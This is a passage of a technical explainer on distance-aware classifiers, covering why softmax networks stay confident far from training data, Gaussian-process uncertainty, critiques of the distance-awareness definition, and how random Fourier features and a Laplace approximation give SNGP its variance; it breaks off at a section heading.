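# Distance-aware neural classifiers and random Fourier features: how length-scale and output-scale shape uncertainty far from the training data

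## Why ordinary classifiers stay confident far from their training data

A neural classifier learns from labelled examples to assign a probability to each class an input might belong to, such as cat, dog or truck for a photograph. Distance-aware classifiers report more uncertainty as an input gets farther from the training examples. One common design replaces a network's last layer with random Fourier features, a set of cosines that use little computation to approximate a statistical model called a Gaussian process. A number called the length-scale sets how far an input must be from the training examples to count as distant, and another, the output-scale, sets how large the uncertainty can become.

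Ordinary classifiers often give high probabilities to inputs unlike anything in their training data, largely because of the arithmetic in their last layer. Distance-aware classifiers are designed to address this known defect.

### Confidence and two kinds of uncertainty

The layers of a network turn an input x into a vector of numbers h(x), its hidden representation. The output layer then computes one score per class, the logit. A function named softmax turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

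p_k = exp(f_k) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the largest of these, 0.67, is the classifier's confidence. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, the first class has probability 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the first logit minus the second.

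A classifier can be unsure for two reasons. If half of all annotators read a smudged digit as a 4 and half as a 9, more labels will not settle the matter, because the labels themselves are noisy. This is aleatoric uncertainty. If a digit classifier receives a photograph of a shoe, the uncertainty comes from missing data and is called epistemic. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give the usual definitions, under which more data can in principle reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty. They add that the split is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and input features.

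Whether uncertainty is reducible can depend on how new data is obtained. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which as much uncertainty as in a fair coin toss remains after any amount of ordinary training data, but a single observation obtained another way removes it. The shoe example is somewhat similar, because training on another million digits would not help. A softmax output of 0.5 for each of two classes can reflect either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty, and nobody can tell which from the output alone.

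The shoe is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning that the process that generated the training data would not plausibly produce it. Researchers call OOD inputs near if they resemble the training classes and far if they don't. For example, CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. For a classifier trained on it, a standard near case is CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other things, and a standard far case is SVHN, which has images of house-number digits.

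### Calibration error and AUROC

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains calibration with an example: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. To compute the expected calibration error, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. If a classifier gets 70 of 100 predictions right at confidence 0.9 and 60 of 100 right at confidence 0.6, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the error is 0.1.

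In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image network was far more confident than accurate, while an old 5-layer network was close to calibrated. More recently, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current-generation models stay calibrated on shifted images where older networks get worse. But those images still show objects from the training classes, whereas the shoe belongs to none of them and so has no correct label to be calibrated against. Low calibration error also doesn't guarantee useful predictions. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) points out that a predictor can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring its input and guessing at random from the overall label frequencies.

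The usual measure of OOD detection is AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input receives a higher uncertainty score than a random in-distribution input. If two OOD inputs score 0.4 and 0.1, and two in-distribution inputs score 0.2 and 0.05, the OOD input scores higher in three of the four pairings of an OOD input with an in-distribution one, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

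AUROC depends only on how examples are ranked, so it can be decent even when the confidence values are far too high. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. Its mean confidence on the noise was 91%. Its confidence on real digits was higher still, and the AUROC was 0.90.

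More recent measurements show that softmax confidence follows distance only loosely. If confidence fell steadily with distance, far OOD images should be much easier to detect than near ones. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.861 on near OOD images and 0.882 on far ones, a difference smaller than the spread between training runs on the far set. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, *RankOOD* (2025) reports the opposite order, with 0.803 for near and 0.778 for far.

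### What a dense output layer measures

An ordinary network ends in a dense layer, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of the entries of h(x) plus a constant. For two classes, the difference between the logits is d = w·h(x) + b, where w is the difference between the two weight vectors. The points with d = 0 form the decision boundary, and |d| / ‖w‖ is the distance of h(x) from that boundary. The training points influence w and b during training but do not appear in the formula for d.

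Suppose the hidden representations of the training data cluster around (3, 0) for one class and (−3, 0) for the other, with w = (1, 0) and b = 0. Inputs with h(x) = (3, 0) and h(x) = (3, 1000) both get confidence 0.95 because they are equally far from the boundary, even though the second is a thousand units from any training example. At (30, 0), also well outside the data, confidence is within 10⁻¹³ of 1. Liu and colleagues make the same point about dense layers, that moving away from the data can leave confidence unchanged or raise it. Softmax also obscures differences in distance from the boundary. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) notes that once confidence has passed about 0.99, points at distances d and 10d from the boundary get practically the same score.

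### ReLU networks along a ray

The discussion so far concerns distance in the hidden space. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a result about distance in the input space. The result covers networks whose hidden units apply the ReLU function max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

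The argument is short. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, the whole network is just a linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many on/off patterns, and the inputs that share a pattern form a convex region. Now take an input x and scale it up to αx with α growing. The ray cannot leave a convex region and later return to it, and there are only finitely many regions, so from some α onward it stays in one region for good. There the logits are f(αx) = αVx + a, with V a fixed matrix and a a fixed vector. Write v_k for the row of V belonging to class k. The lead of class k over class l is then

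α (v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l)

If v_k·x is strictly larger than v_j·x for every other class j, class k's lead over each of them grows without limit and the confidence tends to 1.

The theorem assumes that V never has two identical rows, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak assumption for a normally trained network. The theorem holds for almost every direction x, but not all, because exact ties can occur in exceptional directions.

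A small example network has one input x and two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, x − 2). Its training inputs lie between −1 and 3. The logit of class 1 is 2·max(0, x) − 1.5·max(0, x − 2) − 1, and the logit of class 2 is always 0. Beyond x = 2, both hidden units are active, so the class 1 logit minus the class 2 logit is 0.5x + 2.

| Input x | Logit difference | Confidence in class 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
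| 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.982 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.9991 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.999994 |

To the left of zero, both units are off and both rows of V are zero. The theorem does not apply there because the rows are identical. The logit difference still stays at −1, so the confidence in class 2 stays at 0.731 however far out the input goes.

Temperature scaling, the standard fix for poor calibration, divides all logits by a constant T. With T = 2, the confidence at x = 20 drops to 0.9975, but it still approaches 1 as x grows. Hein and colleagues concluded that only a different architecture could remove the problem, although Gillis and Trappenberg say a later Bayesian treatment of the last layer fixed it.

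Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until their networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, since pixel values have a fixed range and the theorem assumes an unbounded input space. Even after the researchers clipped the pixels to that range, the ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images. Retraining with adversarially chosen noise images, with equal probability for every class as the target, cut that share to between 0 and about 50% but did not prevent high confidence on the unclipped inputs.

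Overconfidence can arise even when only some of the inputs grow. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to a forecaster that takes a brain scan and a time. A fixed scan only adds to the first layer's constants, so increasing the time alone is enough to produce overconfidence.

Later work narrows what the theorem explains. Many current networks contain layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error, a single such layer keeps the expected output bounded at any distance from the data. The bound holds for almost all popular activation functions. Without such a layer, the expected output of these networks grows without limit for some training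 sets. So the logits of a modern network need not grow without limit, but a bounded logit difference can still be large, and a difference of 12 already gives a confidence of 0.999994.

*Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) cites 2021 work by Pearce and colleagues, who report that out-of-distribution inputs often produce smaller activations than familiar inputs and overlap with them in the last layer. According to Pearce and colleagues, this overlap hurts detection more in practice than extrapolation does.

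### Other uncertainty scores, and ensembles

One might hope to escape by reading something other than the top probability, or by training several networks and watching for disagreement. In 2021 Ulmer and Cinà, in *Know Your Limits*, showed that neither step is enough in general. They scale a single feature of the input and leave the others alone. Their main assumption is that in the region where the input ends up, the matrix V of each network has no zero entries, meaning that every logit keeps responding to every feature. Under that assumption four scores settle at fixed values as the feature grows:

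- the maximum softmax probability;
- the class variance, which is how much the networks' probabilities vary, averaged over classes;
- the predictive entropy, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction and is largest when all classes are equally likely;
- the approximate mutual information, which is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual networks, and which serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

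An uncertainty score that levels off far from the data need not be low. Suppose that, far from the data, four of five networks assign probability 1 to class A and the fifth assigns probability 1 to class B. The averaged prediction is 0.8 against 0.2, the class variance is 0.16, and the entropy and mutual information are both 0.50. These scores indicate considerable disagreement, but they would be the same at a hundred times the distance. If all five networks had agreed, the variance, entropy and mutual information would be zero. The limit depends on how the networks extrapolate, which ordinary training does not control.

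The assumption fails where a decision boundary runs parallel to the scaled feature, because some entry of V is then zero. This affected about 6.3% of the plotted points in one of Ulmer and Cinà's two-dimensional examples. An ensemble trained to keep its members diverse showed fewer of the flat regions than an ordinary one. The proof does not cover categorical features, because they cannot be scaled to infinity.

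### The Gaussian process as a contrast

Some classifiers do become unsure far away. Hein and colleagues proved a companion result for networks that build each logit from bumps centred on the training points, f_k(x) = Σᵢ c_kᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²). Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point, and let C be the largest total difference Σᵢ |c_kᵢ − c_lᵢ| between the coefficients of two classes. Every one of the K class probabilities lies within ε of 1/K once

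r² ≥ (1/γ) log( C / log(1 + Kε) )

With two classes, γ = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.5 is enough.

Equal probabilities are still ambiguous between a shoe and a smudged digit. A Gaussian process separates the two cases, because it supplies a variance along with its prediction. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and a kernel k(x, x') gives the covariance between the values at x and x'. The RBF kernel is

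k(x, x') = σ² exp(−‖x − x'‖² / 2ℓ²)

The output-scale σ is the amplitude, so the function value at every input has variance σ² before training. The length-scale ℓ is the distance over which correlation fades. The function values at two inputs have correlation 0.61 when the inputs are ℓ apart and 0.01 when they are 3ℓ apart.

Suppose now that there are n training inputs with observed values y, each carrying noise of variance s². Let K be the n × n matrix of covariances between training inputs, and k(x) the list of covariances between a new input x and each of them. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, give the posterior mean and variance, which for a single new input are

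m(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

v(x) = σ² − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed values y, with weights that depend on how strongly x correlates with each training input and how strongly the training inputs correlate with one another. The variance is the prior variance minus the reduction due to the training inputs. For a fixed kernel and noise level, the variance at x depends only on where the training inputs lie, not on the observed values.

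With one noise-free training point of value 3, ℓ = 1 and σ = 2, the mean is 3 and the variance is 0 at that point. One unit away, the mean is 1.82 and the variance is 2.53. Three units away, they are 0.03 and 3.9995. Far from all the data, every entry of k(x) goes to zero, so the mean returns to 0 and the variance to σ², which is 4 here. When the function is a two-class logit difference, a mean of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half. A smudged digit close to many training examples can also have a mean of 0, but its variance will be small.

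The two formulas need an approximation for classification because class labels are not noisy measurements of a logit. Inverting an n × n matrix also takes time proportional to n³. Liu and colleagues say that a Gaussian process applied directly to high-dimensional inputs, such as images, tends to generalize poorly. Practical designs therefore measure distance between hidden representations h(x) and replace the exact kernel with random features.

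## What distance awareness means and whether good uncertainty requires it

Liu and colleagues used the term "distance awareness" for the property that Gaussian processes have and dense layers lack, and argued that a classifier needs it for high-quality uncertainty estimates. The intuition holds up fairly well, but the formal definition fails on some simple data, where it counts an empty region as closer to the training data than the training points themselves. Their argument also supports a weaker conclusion than the one they drew.

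### The definition

Suppose a classifier learned from inputs in some part of the input space, the training domain. Let d_X(x, x') measure the distance between two inputs, and let d(x) be the average of d_X(x, x') over training inputs x'. Liu and colleagues call the classifier distance aware if some summary u(x) of its prediction, such as the entropy or the variance, satisfies

u(x) = v(d(x))

for a monotonic function v. Monotonic has to mean strictly increasing here, since otherwise a model that reports the same uncertainty everywhere would qualify. Two years earlier, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, had averaged the squared distance instead.

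The metric d_X only has to be "suitable". For sentences, Liu and colleagues have in mind similarity of meaning, not the number of words that differ. If an uncertainty score is 0 on every training input, we can define the distance between two inputs as the difference between their scores. The average distance from x to the training inputs is then the score of x, so the score automatically meets the definition. The definition therefore restricts the score only if we choose the metric independently of it. An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of the 2020 paper doubted that straight-line distance was a reasonable metric for images.

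The same model can also look distance aware under one summary of its uncertainty and much less so under another. In 2020 Liu and colleagues plotted uncertainty for two-dimensional problems with 500 training points in each of two classes, computing it once from the variance of the logit and once from how close the predicted probability was to one half. The decision boundary had more influence on the second measure.

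### The minimax argument

The case for distance awareness rests on a worst-case analysis with these premises:

- **A strictly proper scoring rule measures the quality of a prediction.** This is a loss whose expected value is smallest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The log score, −log p_y for true class y, is an example. So is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the others). Calibration error doesn't qualify, because a predictor that ignores its input can also bring it to zero.
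- **Labels outside the training domain are unconstrained.** The training data come only from inside the domain, and nothing guarantees that labels outside it follow the same pattern.
- **The model should minimize its worst-case loss.** Liu and colleagues describe a game against "nature", an opponent who may choose whichever labels outside the domain hurt the model most.

The best prediction outside the domain is therefore uniform, with probability 1/K for each of the K classes. For the log score, this follows because the smallest probability the model gives is at most 1/K. The opponent picks that class, so the loss is at least log K, and it equals log K only if all the probabilities are equal. With two classes, a prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 has a worst-case log score of 2.30, while the uniform prediction scores 0.69 whichever class is correct. The corresponding Brier scores are 1.62 and 0.50.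 Liu and colleagues prove the result for the Bregman scores, a family that includes both of these, using a theorem that the maximum-entropy distribution is optimal in the worst case.

Inside the domain the model should keep the prediction it has learned, p_IND. Liu and colleagues combine the two cases into one formula, where π is the probability that x belongs to the training domain:

p(y | x) = π · p_IND(y | x) + (1 − π) · 1/K

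Applying this formula requires judging whether x belongs to the domain. Liu and colleagues infer that a model needs a good measure of the distance between x and the training data, and they call distance awareness a necessary condition for high-quality uncertainty estimates.

One NeurIPS reviewer asked how the solution to a worst-case problem could depend on the true distribution, which the opponent is supposed to choose. According to the appendix of both papers, the theorem takes π as given. It is meant to show that an optimal prediction has to use π, and it doesn't explain how to compute π.

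### How well the premises hold

Using a proper scoring rule seems right, but the uniform answer also depends on the score treating all classes alike. A three-class Brier score is still strictly proper if squared errors on the first class count four times as much as errors on the other two, but the worst-case optimal prediction is then 0.44 for the first class and 0.28 for each of the others. Such a score might well suit a medical classifier for which one missed diagnosis is much worse than another.

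A second difficulty is that every scoring rule needs a true label, and the shoe shown to a digit classifier has none. Liu and colleagues note a similar problem with a weather chatbot, where requests about other topics usually don't match any of its labels. For such inputs, a system that can decline to answer needs a reliable warning more than a uniform prediction.

The most debatable assumption is that there is an adversary, and Liu and colleagues limit it in a footnote. They call the uniform strategy conservative and tie it to two conditions, that the labels outside the domain are adversarial and that all the classes are distinct in meaning. A cancer model meets them if the true label could be a different cancer that needs a completely different treatment. Their counterexample is a pickup truck shown to a classifier whose classes include trucks. Suppose nine in ten people, forced to choose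 among CIFAR-10's ten classes, would call the pickup a truck, and the tenth would call it an automobile. Predicting 0.9 for truck and 0.1 for automobile then gives an expected Brier score of 0.18, compared with 0.90 for the uniform prediction. The adversarial assumption is therefore weakest for near OOD inputs and strongest for far ones.

The theorem also covers the formula only when π is 0 or 1, because its proof divides the input space into two parts that do not overlap. In those cases the formula returns either the learned prediction or the uniform one. When an input has even odds of belonging to the domain, the formula is not the worst-case optimum. For example, it turns a learned prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.7 and 0.3. If an opponent then assigns the second class to every case that turns out to lie outside the domain, the true frequencies are 0.45 and 0.55, and the expected Brier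 score is 0.62. Predicting one half for each class would give a better expected score, 0.50, whatever the true frequencies.

So the theorem supports a yes-or-no judgment about whether an input is in the training domain. A model could make that judgment without its uncertainty rising steadily with distance, and the theorem does not show that a steady rise is better. Another NeurIPS reviewer wrote that it was "still arguable" why distance awareness should be decisive.

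In the discussion at the end of their 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues take a milder position, describing distance to the decision boundary and distance to the training data as equally important tools. They recommend distance to the boundary for finding ambiguous examples when test inputs always come from the same process as the training data, and distance to the data when safety matters and the inputs are likely to shift. This seems more defensible than calling distance awareness necessary, since the minimax argument doesn't cover a model that only receives inputs from its training domain.

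### A ring of training data

Suppose the training inputs lie evenly on a circle of radius r, with nothing inside it. The centre is at distance r from every training input, so its mean distance is r. For a point on the circle, the distance to another point at angle θ around the circle is 2r sin(θ/2). Averaging over all angles gives

(1/2π) ∫₀^{2π} 2r sin(θ/2) dθ = 4r/π ≈ 1.27r

The empty centre thus has a smaller mean distance than the training inputs. If distance is measured in a straight line, a model that satisfied the definition would have to be more certain at the centre than on its training data.

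The squared distance used in 2020 makes the problem slightly worse, because the mean squared distance is r² at the centre and 2r² on the circle. For any data set, the mean squared distance from x to the training inputs equals the squared distance from x to the average training input, plus a constant. The average training input therefore always counts as the closest point, even if no data is near it.

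The ring is also a counterexample to the claim that good uncertainty requires distance awareness, at least under straight-line distance. If the centre lies outside the training domain, the minimax solution predicts a uniform distribution there and may be confident on the circle. It can therefore fail Liu and colleagues' definition of distance awareness even though it is optimal by their own criterion.

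A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel can avoid the mistake. Put 12 training inputs evenly on a circle of radius 3, and set both the output-scale σ and the noise variance s² to 1. The variance formula from the previous section then gives these values:

| Length-scale ℓ | Variance at the centre | Variance at a training input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

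With a length-scale of 1, the centre is three length-scales from all the data and keeps nearly all of its prior variance. As a point moves outward from the centre, its mean distance to the data rises from 3 to about 3.8 at the circle and keeps rising beyond it. The variance falls from 0.999 to 0.48 and then climbs back towards 1, so it can't be a monotonic function of the mean distance. Liu and colleagues present the RBF Gaussian process as the classic model that satisfies their definition, but in general it doesn't, and in this example that is an advantage.

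With a length-scale of 6, the Gaussian process, like the definition, wrongly assigns less uncertainty to the centre of the circle than to the training inputs. All 12 training inputs are 3 units from the centre and informative about it, while a training input is up to 6 units from those on the far side of the circle, which are less informative about it. The kernel alone doesn't prevent this mistake if the length-scale is too long for the gaps in the data.

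D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, ran a similar test with 50 training points on two concentric rings, one with radii from 3 to 4 and the other from 8 to 9. An RBF Gaussian process with a length-scale of 1 had high uncertainty in both the empty centre and the gap between the rings, but a Gaussian process with the kernel corresponding to an infinitely wide ReLU network did not.

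### Nearest neighbours, density and calibration

An obvious fix is to use the distance to the nearest training input, which is r at the centre of the ring and 0 on the ring. Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2025) explicitly made this change in *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* and introduced a score to go with it. The score is the share of sampled inputs at which uncertainty does not fall in the direction away from the nearest training input (in practice, the nearest of a few selected training inputs).

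*Draining Fictitious Knots* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2026) measured this score on two regression tasks. A Gaussian process scored 100% on a two-dimensional function and 99.55% on face images reduced to 100 numbers each. Ensembles of five networks scored between 45% and 53%, about what random directions would give. However, the score counts flat uncertainty as a success, so a model that reported the same uncertainty everywhere would also score 100%.

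The variance of a Gaussian process also depends on more than the distance to the nearest training input. In the ring example with a length-scale of 3, the centre and a point at radius 6 can both be 3 units from the nearest training input, but the variance is 0.33 at the centre and 0.76 at the outer point. The variance is lower at the centre because there is training data on all sides, and all of it affects the variance.

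Some methods measure uncertainty directly by distance rather than through the model. *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) describes a score equal to the average distance to the K nearest training inputs, measured in either the input space or the last hidden layer. Setting K = 1 gives the distance to the nearest training input, and setting K to the size of the training set gives the mean distance of Liu and colleagues. A small K handles the ring correctly.

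*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) uses a looser definition, requiring only that the variance be smallest near the training data and increase with distance. SNGP, the design of Liu and colleagues, passes the paper's test on three clusters of 200 points each. This definition is vague about gaps and rings, but it fits how a Gaussian process with a sensible length-scale behaves.

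Gaussian process variance is more closely related to density than to either kind of distance. A kernel density estimate places a small bump on each training input and adds up the bumps. D'Angelo and Henning point out that the variance of an RBF Gaussian process is a constant minus a weighted sum of very similar bumps. Loosely speaking, then, the variance is a constant minus the density of the inputs.

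Where data are plentiful, a large difference in density can still make little difference to the variance. With σ² and s² both equal to 1, the variance is 1/11 after ten observations at a single input and 1/1001 after a thousand. The density differs by a factor of a hundred, but both variances are far below the prior value of 1. This is arguably desirable. A rare dog breed with only ten photographs in the training set has a low density, yet a new photograph of the breed isn't far from the data.

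Neither density nor distance determines what counts as out-of-distribution (OOD). D'Angelo and Henning give the example of images that lie on a thin surface in the space of all pixel values. A little noise can push an image off this surface, where the density is zero, but few people would call the noisy image OOD. They conclude that any guarantee about OOD detection has to start from a definition of OOD, and that no universal definition exists.

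Calibration is separate from distance awareness. Dividing a distance-aware uncertainty by a thousand keeps it distance aware, because the order of the inputs stays the same. Its AUROC doesn't change either, but its values may now be far too small. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) lists distance awareness as one of four requirements for an error bound. The bound should also hold for every admissible function, be not much wider than necessary, and require little computation.

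### The prior over functions

D'Angelo and Henning's main objection is that a Bayesian model computes its uncertainty without measuring how common inputs like x are. The model starts from a prior over functions and discards those that fit the data badly. Its uncertainty at x is how much the remaining functions disagree at x.

They illustrate the point with a model that allows only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. Once the data show that g is correct, no disagreement remains, so the model is certain at any distance from the data, even though its inference is flawless.

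More realistic priors show the same effect. An infinitely wide Bayesian network is a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the activation function, so researchers can compute its uncertainty exactly for regression. D'Angelo and Henning did this for data in two clusters. With ReLU activations, the uncertainty did not follow the clusters, although the predictions on the training data were good. The ReLU kernel's prior variance changes with the magnitude of the input, and its values are not a function of distance. The inference was exact, so a better approximation would not fix the problem.

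Distance awareness can also conflict with good prediction. D'Angelo and Henning fitted 35 noisy points from a sine wave, once with an RBF kernel and once with a periodic kernel, which assumes a repeating pattern. The periodic kernel had the lower average error on held-out data, 0.014 against 0.029, although the spreads of the two overlap. It also remained confident far outside the range of the data. If the function does repeat, that confidence is justified, and making uncertainty rise with distance would discard what is known about the function.

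Defenders of the Gaussian process can reasonably reply that distance awareness is an assumption the modeller builds in, and that it improves the uncertainty only when it suits the problem. D'Angelo and Henning themselves treat the RBF kernel as an exception, at least for regression in few dimensions. Under an RBF prior, function values at distant inputs are almost independent, so observations in one place give almost no information about another. This is close to the premise that labels outside the training domain are unconstrained. Accepting that premise for shoes and digits is a reason to choose an RBF prior, while knowing that the function is periodic is a reason not to.

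The reply's comparison with density estimation relies on the exact variance formula for regression, and D'Angelo and Henning caution that it does not carry over directly to classification. The reply also assumes that straight-line distance is meaningful. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes on pairs of handwritten digits, with 1,000 images per pair, and tested them on other digits and on pictures of clothing. Some of these foreign images were closer in pixel distance to the training images than some test images of the trained digits were. No length-scale can then separate the two groups, and the RBF kernel did not stand out from the other kernels at detecting foreign images. D'Angelo and Henning suggest that a metric based on image similarity might overcome this. Distance between hidden representations is one attempt at such a metric, but it works only if the hidden layers keep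 different inputs apart.

D'Angelo and Henning also found that a network whose hidden units compute cosines behaves much like the RBF Gaussian process. Its kernel is nearly an RBF kernel at infinite width, and networks of moderate width already showed similar uncertainty on the two clusters. Random Fourier features are a layer of such cosines, with frequencies that stay fixed during training.

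## How a classifier built on random Fourier features computes its uncertainty

A layer of fixed random cosines can stand in for an RBF kernel because of Bochner's theorem, a result from Fourier analysis. The theorem concerns kernels that depend only on the difference δ = x − x' between two inputs. A continuous function of δ is a valid kernel exactly when it is the Fourier transform of a finite non-negative measure. If the kernel equals 1 at δ = 0, that measure is a probability distribution over frequencies ω, and

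k(δ) = E[cos(ω·δ)]

where the average runs over ω. For the RBF kernel with σ = 1, the frequencies are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/ℓ in every direction. A short length-scale therefore goes with high frequencies.

In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), Rahimi and Recht turned the theorem into an algorithm. The kernel is an average over frequencies, so averaging over D randomly drawn frequencies gives an estimate of it.

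### Building the features

Let A be a matrix with D rows of independent standard normal numbers, and let b be a list of D phases, each uniform between 0 and 2π. Both stay fixed once drawn. The random Fourier features of an input x are

φ(x) = σ √(2/D) cos(Ax/ℓ + b)

with the cosine applied to each of the D entries. Multiplying the features of two inputs entry by entry and adding up gives an average, over the D rows a and their phases b, of

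2σ² cos(a·x/ℓ + b) cos(a·x'/ℓ + b)

The product rule 2 cos α cos β = cos(α − β) + cos(α + β) splits this into

σ² cos(a·(x − x')/ℓ) + σ² cos(a·(x + x')/ℓ + 2b)

The second term averages to zero because the random phase 2b is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle. The first term does not contain b, and by Bochner's theorem its average over a is σ² exp(−‖x − x'‖² / 2ℓ²). So φ(x)·φ(x') approximates k(x, x').

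The following example is small enough to check by hand. It uses four features, σ = ℓ = 1, and two one-dimensional inputs, 0 and 1.

| Frequency a | Phase b | cos(b) | cos(a + b) | Twice the product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.878 | 0.697 | 1.223 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | −0.416 | −0.904 | 0.752 |
| 1.1 | 3.6 | −0.897 | −0.012 | 0.022 |
| 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.469 | 0.869 | 0.815 |

The last column averages 0.70, and the exact kernel value is 0.61. For the inputs 0 and 3, the same four features give −0.37, while the exact value is 0.01. Four features are far too few, but the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√D, where D is the number of features. Liu and colleagues used 1,024 features for images and 2,048 for text.

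### A distribution over the output weights

The practical gain is that a Gaussian process becomes a linear model. Take a two-class problem with a single logit, and let

f(x) = φ(x)·β

where β is a list of D weights, each with an independent standard normal prior. Before any data are seen, the covariance between f(x) and f(x') is φ(x)·φ(x'), which is approximately the RBF kernel. A distribution over functions has been replaced by one over D numbers.

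In a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), the features are computed from the hidden representation h(x), so from here on φ(x) means φ(h(x)). "Spectral-normalized" refers to a limit on how much the hidden layers can stretch distances. Ordinary gradient descent fits β and the hidden layers together, minimizing the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty ½‖β‖² from the prior. Gradients pass through the cosines to the hidden layers.

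This gives the best weights β̂ but no measure of their uncertainty. The exact regression formula doesn't apply to class labels, so Liu and colleagues use a Laplace approximation. This is a Gaussian centred on β̂ whose precision (inverse covariance) matrix is the curvature of the penalized loss at β̂.

The curvature is easy to find. Let p be the predicted probability of the first class for one training example. The second derivative of its cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), whichever label is correct. The logit is φ·β, so the second derivative with respect to the weights is p(1 − p)φφᵀ, a D × D matrix. The penalty contributes the identity matrix I, and the total is

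Σ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

with the sum over all N training examples. The logit at a new input then has mean and variance

m(x) = φ(x)·β̂

v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x)

A standard matrix identity turns this variance back into the Gaussian process formula for regression, with kernel values φ(x)·φ(x'), except that the noise variance s² differs between examples and equals 1 / (pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). A label whose example has p = 0.5 therefore reduces the variance as much as one measurement of the logit with noise variance 4.

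If the only training example is at h = 0 and has p = 0.5, with σ = ℓ = 1 as before, the variance is as follows.

| Distance from the training example | Exact kernel | The four features above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

A single label lowers the variance at its own location by only a fifth. A hundred examples at the same place, all with p = 0.5, would lower it to 0.04. In the last row, the variance three length-scales away should be almost exactly 1, and the error comes from using few features.

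### Confident training examples count for little

The weight p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. If the hundred examples all had p = 0.99, the variance at their location would be 0.50, more than ten times the variance if they all had p = 0.5. The loss is nearly flat once a prediction is confident and correct, so a wide range of model weights fits such an example about equally well.

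This matters for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. If a network assigns probability 0.9999 to the correct class on each of 50,000 training examples, the weights add up to about 5, the same as for 20 examples with p = 0.5. With σ = 1 and training data spread over many places, the variance would stay close to 1 nearly everywhere, including on the training data. The classifier would still be distance aware, but its variance would be only slightly higher far from the training data than near it.

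Some implementations omit the weights. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) describes a version of SNGP whose precision matrix is I plus the unweighted sum of φφᵀ, which is the regression formula with noise variance 1. A hundred examples in one place then reduce the variance there to about 0.01, however confident the network is. However, this formula is no longer the Laplace approximation for a classification loss.

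Liu and colleagues note that the Laplace approximation becomes exact as the training set grows. This result assumes fixed features, so more data reduces the error from approximating the posterior over β with a Gaussian, but not the error from approximating an RBF kernel with D cosines.

### Two meanings of τ

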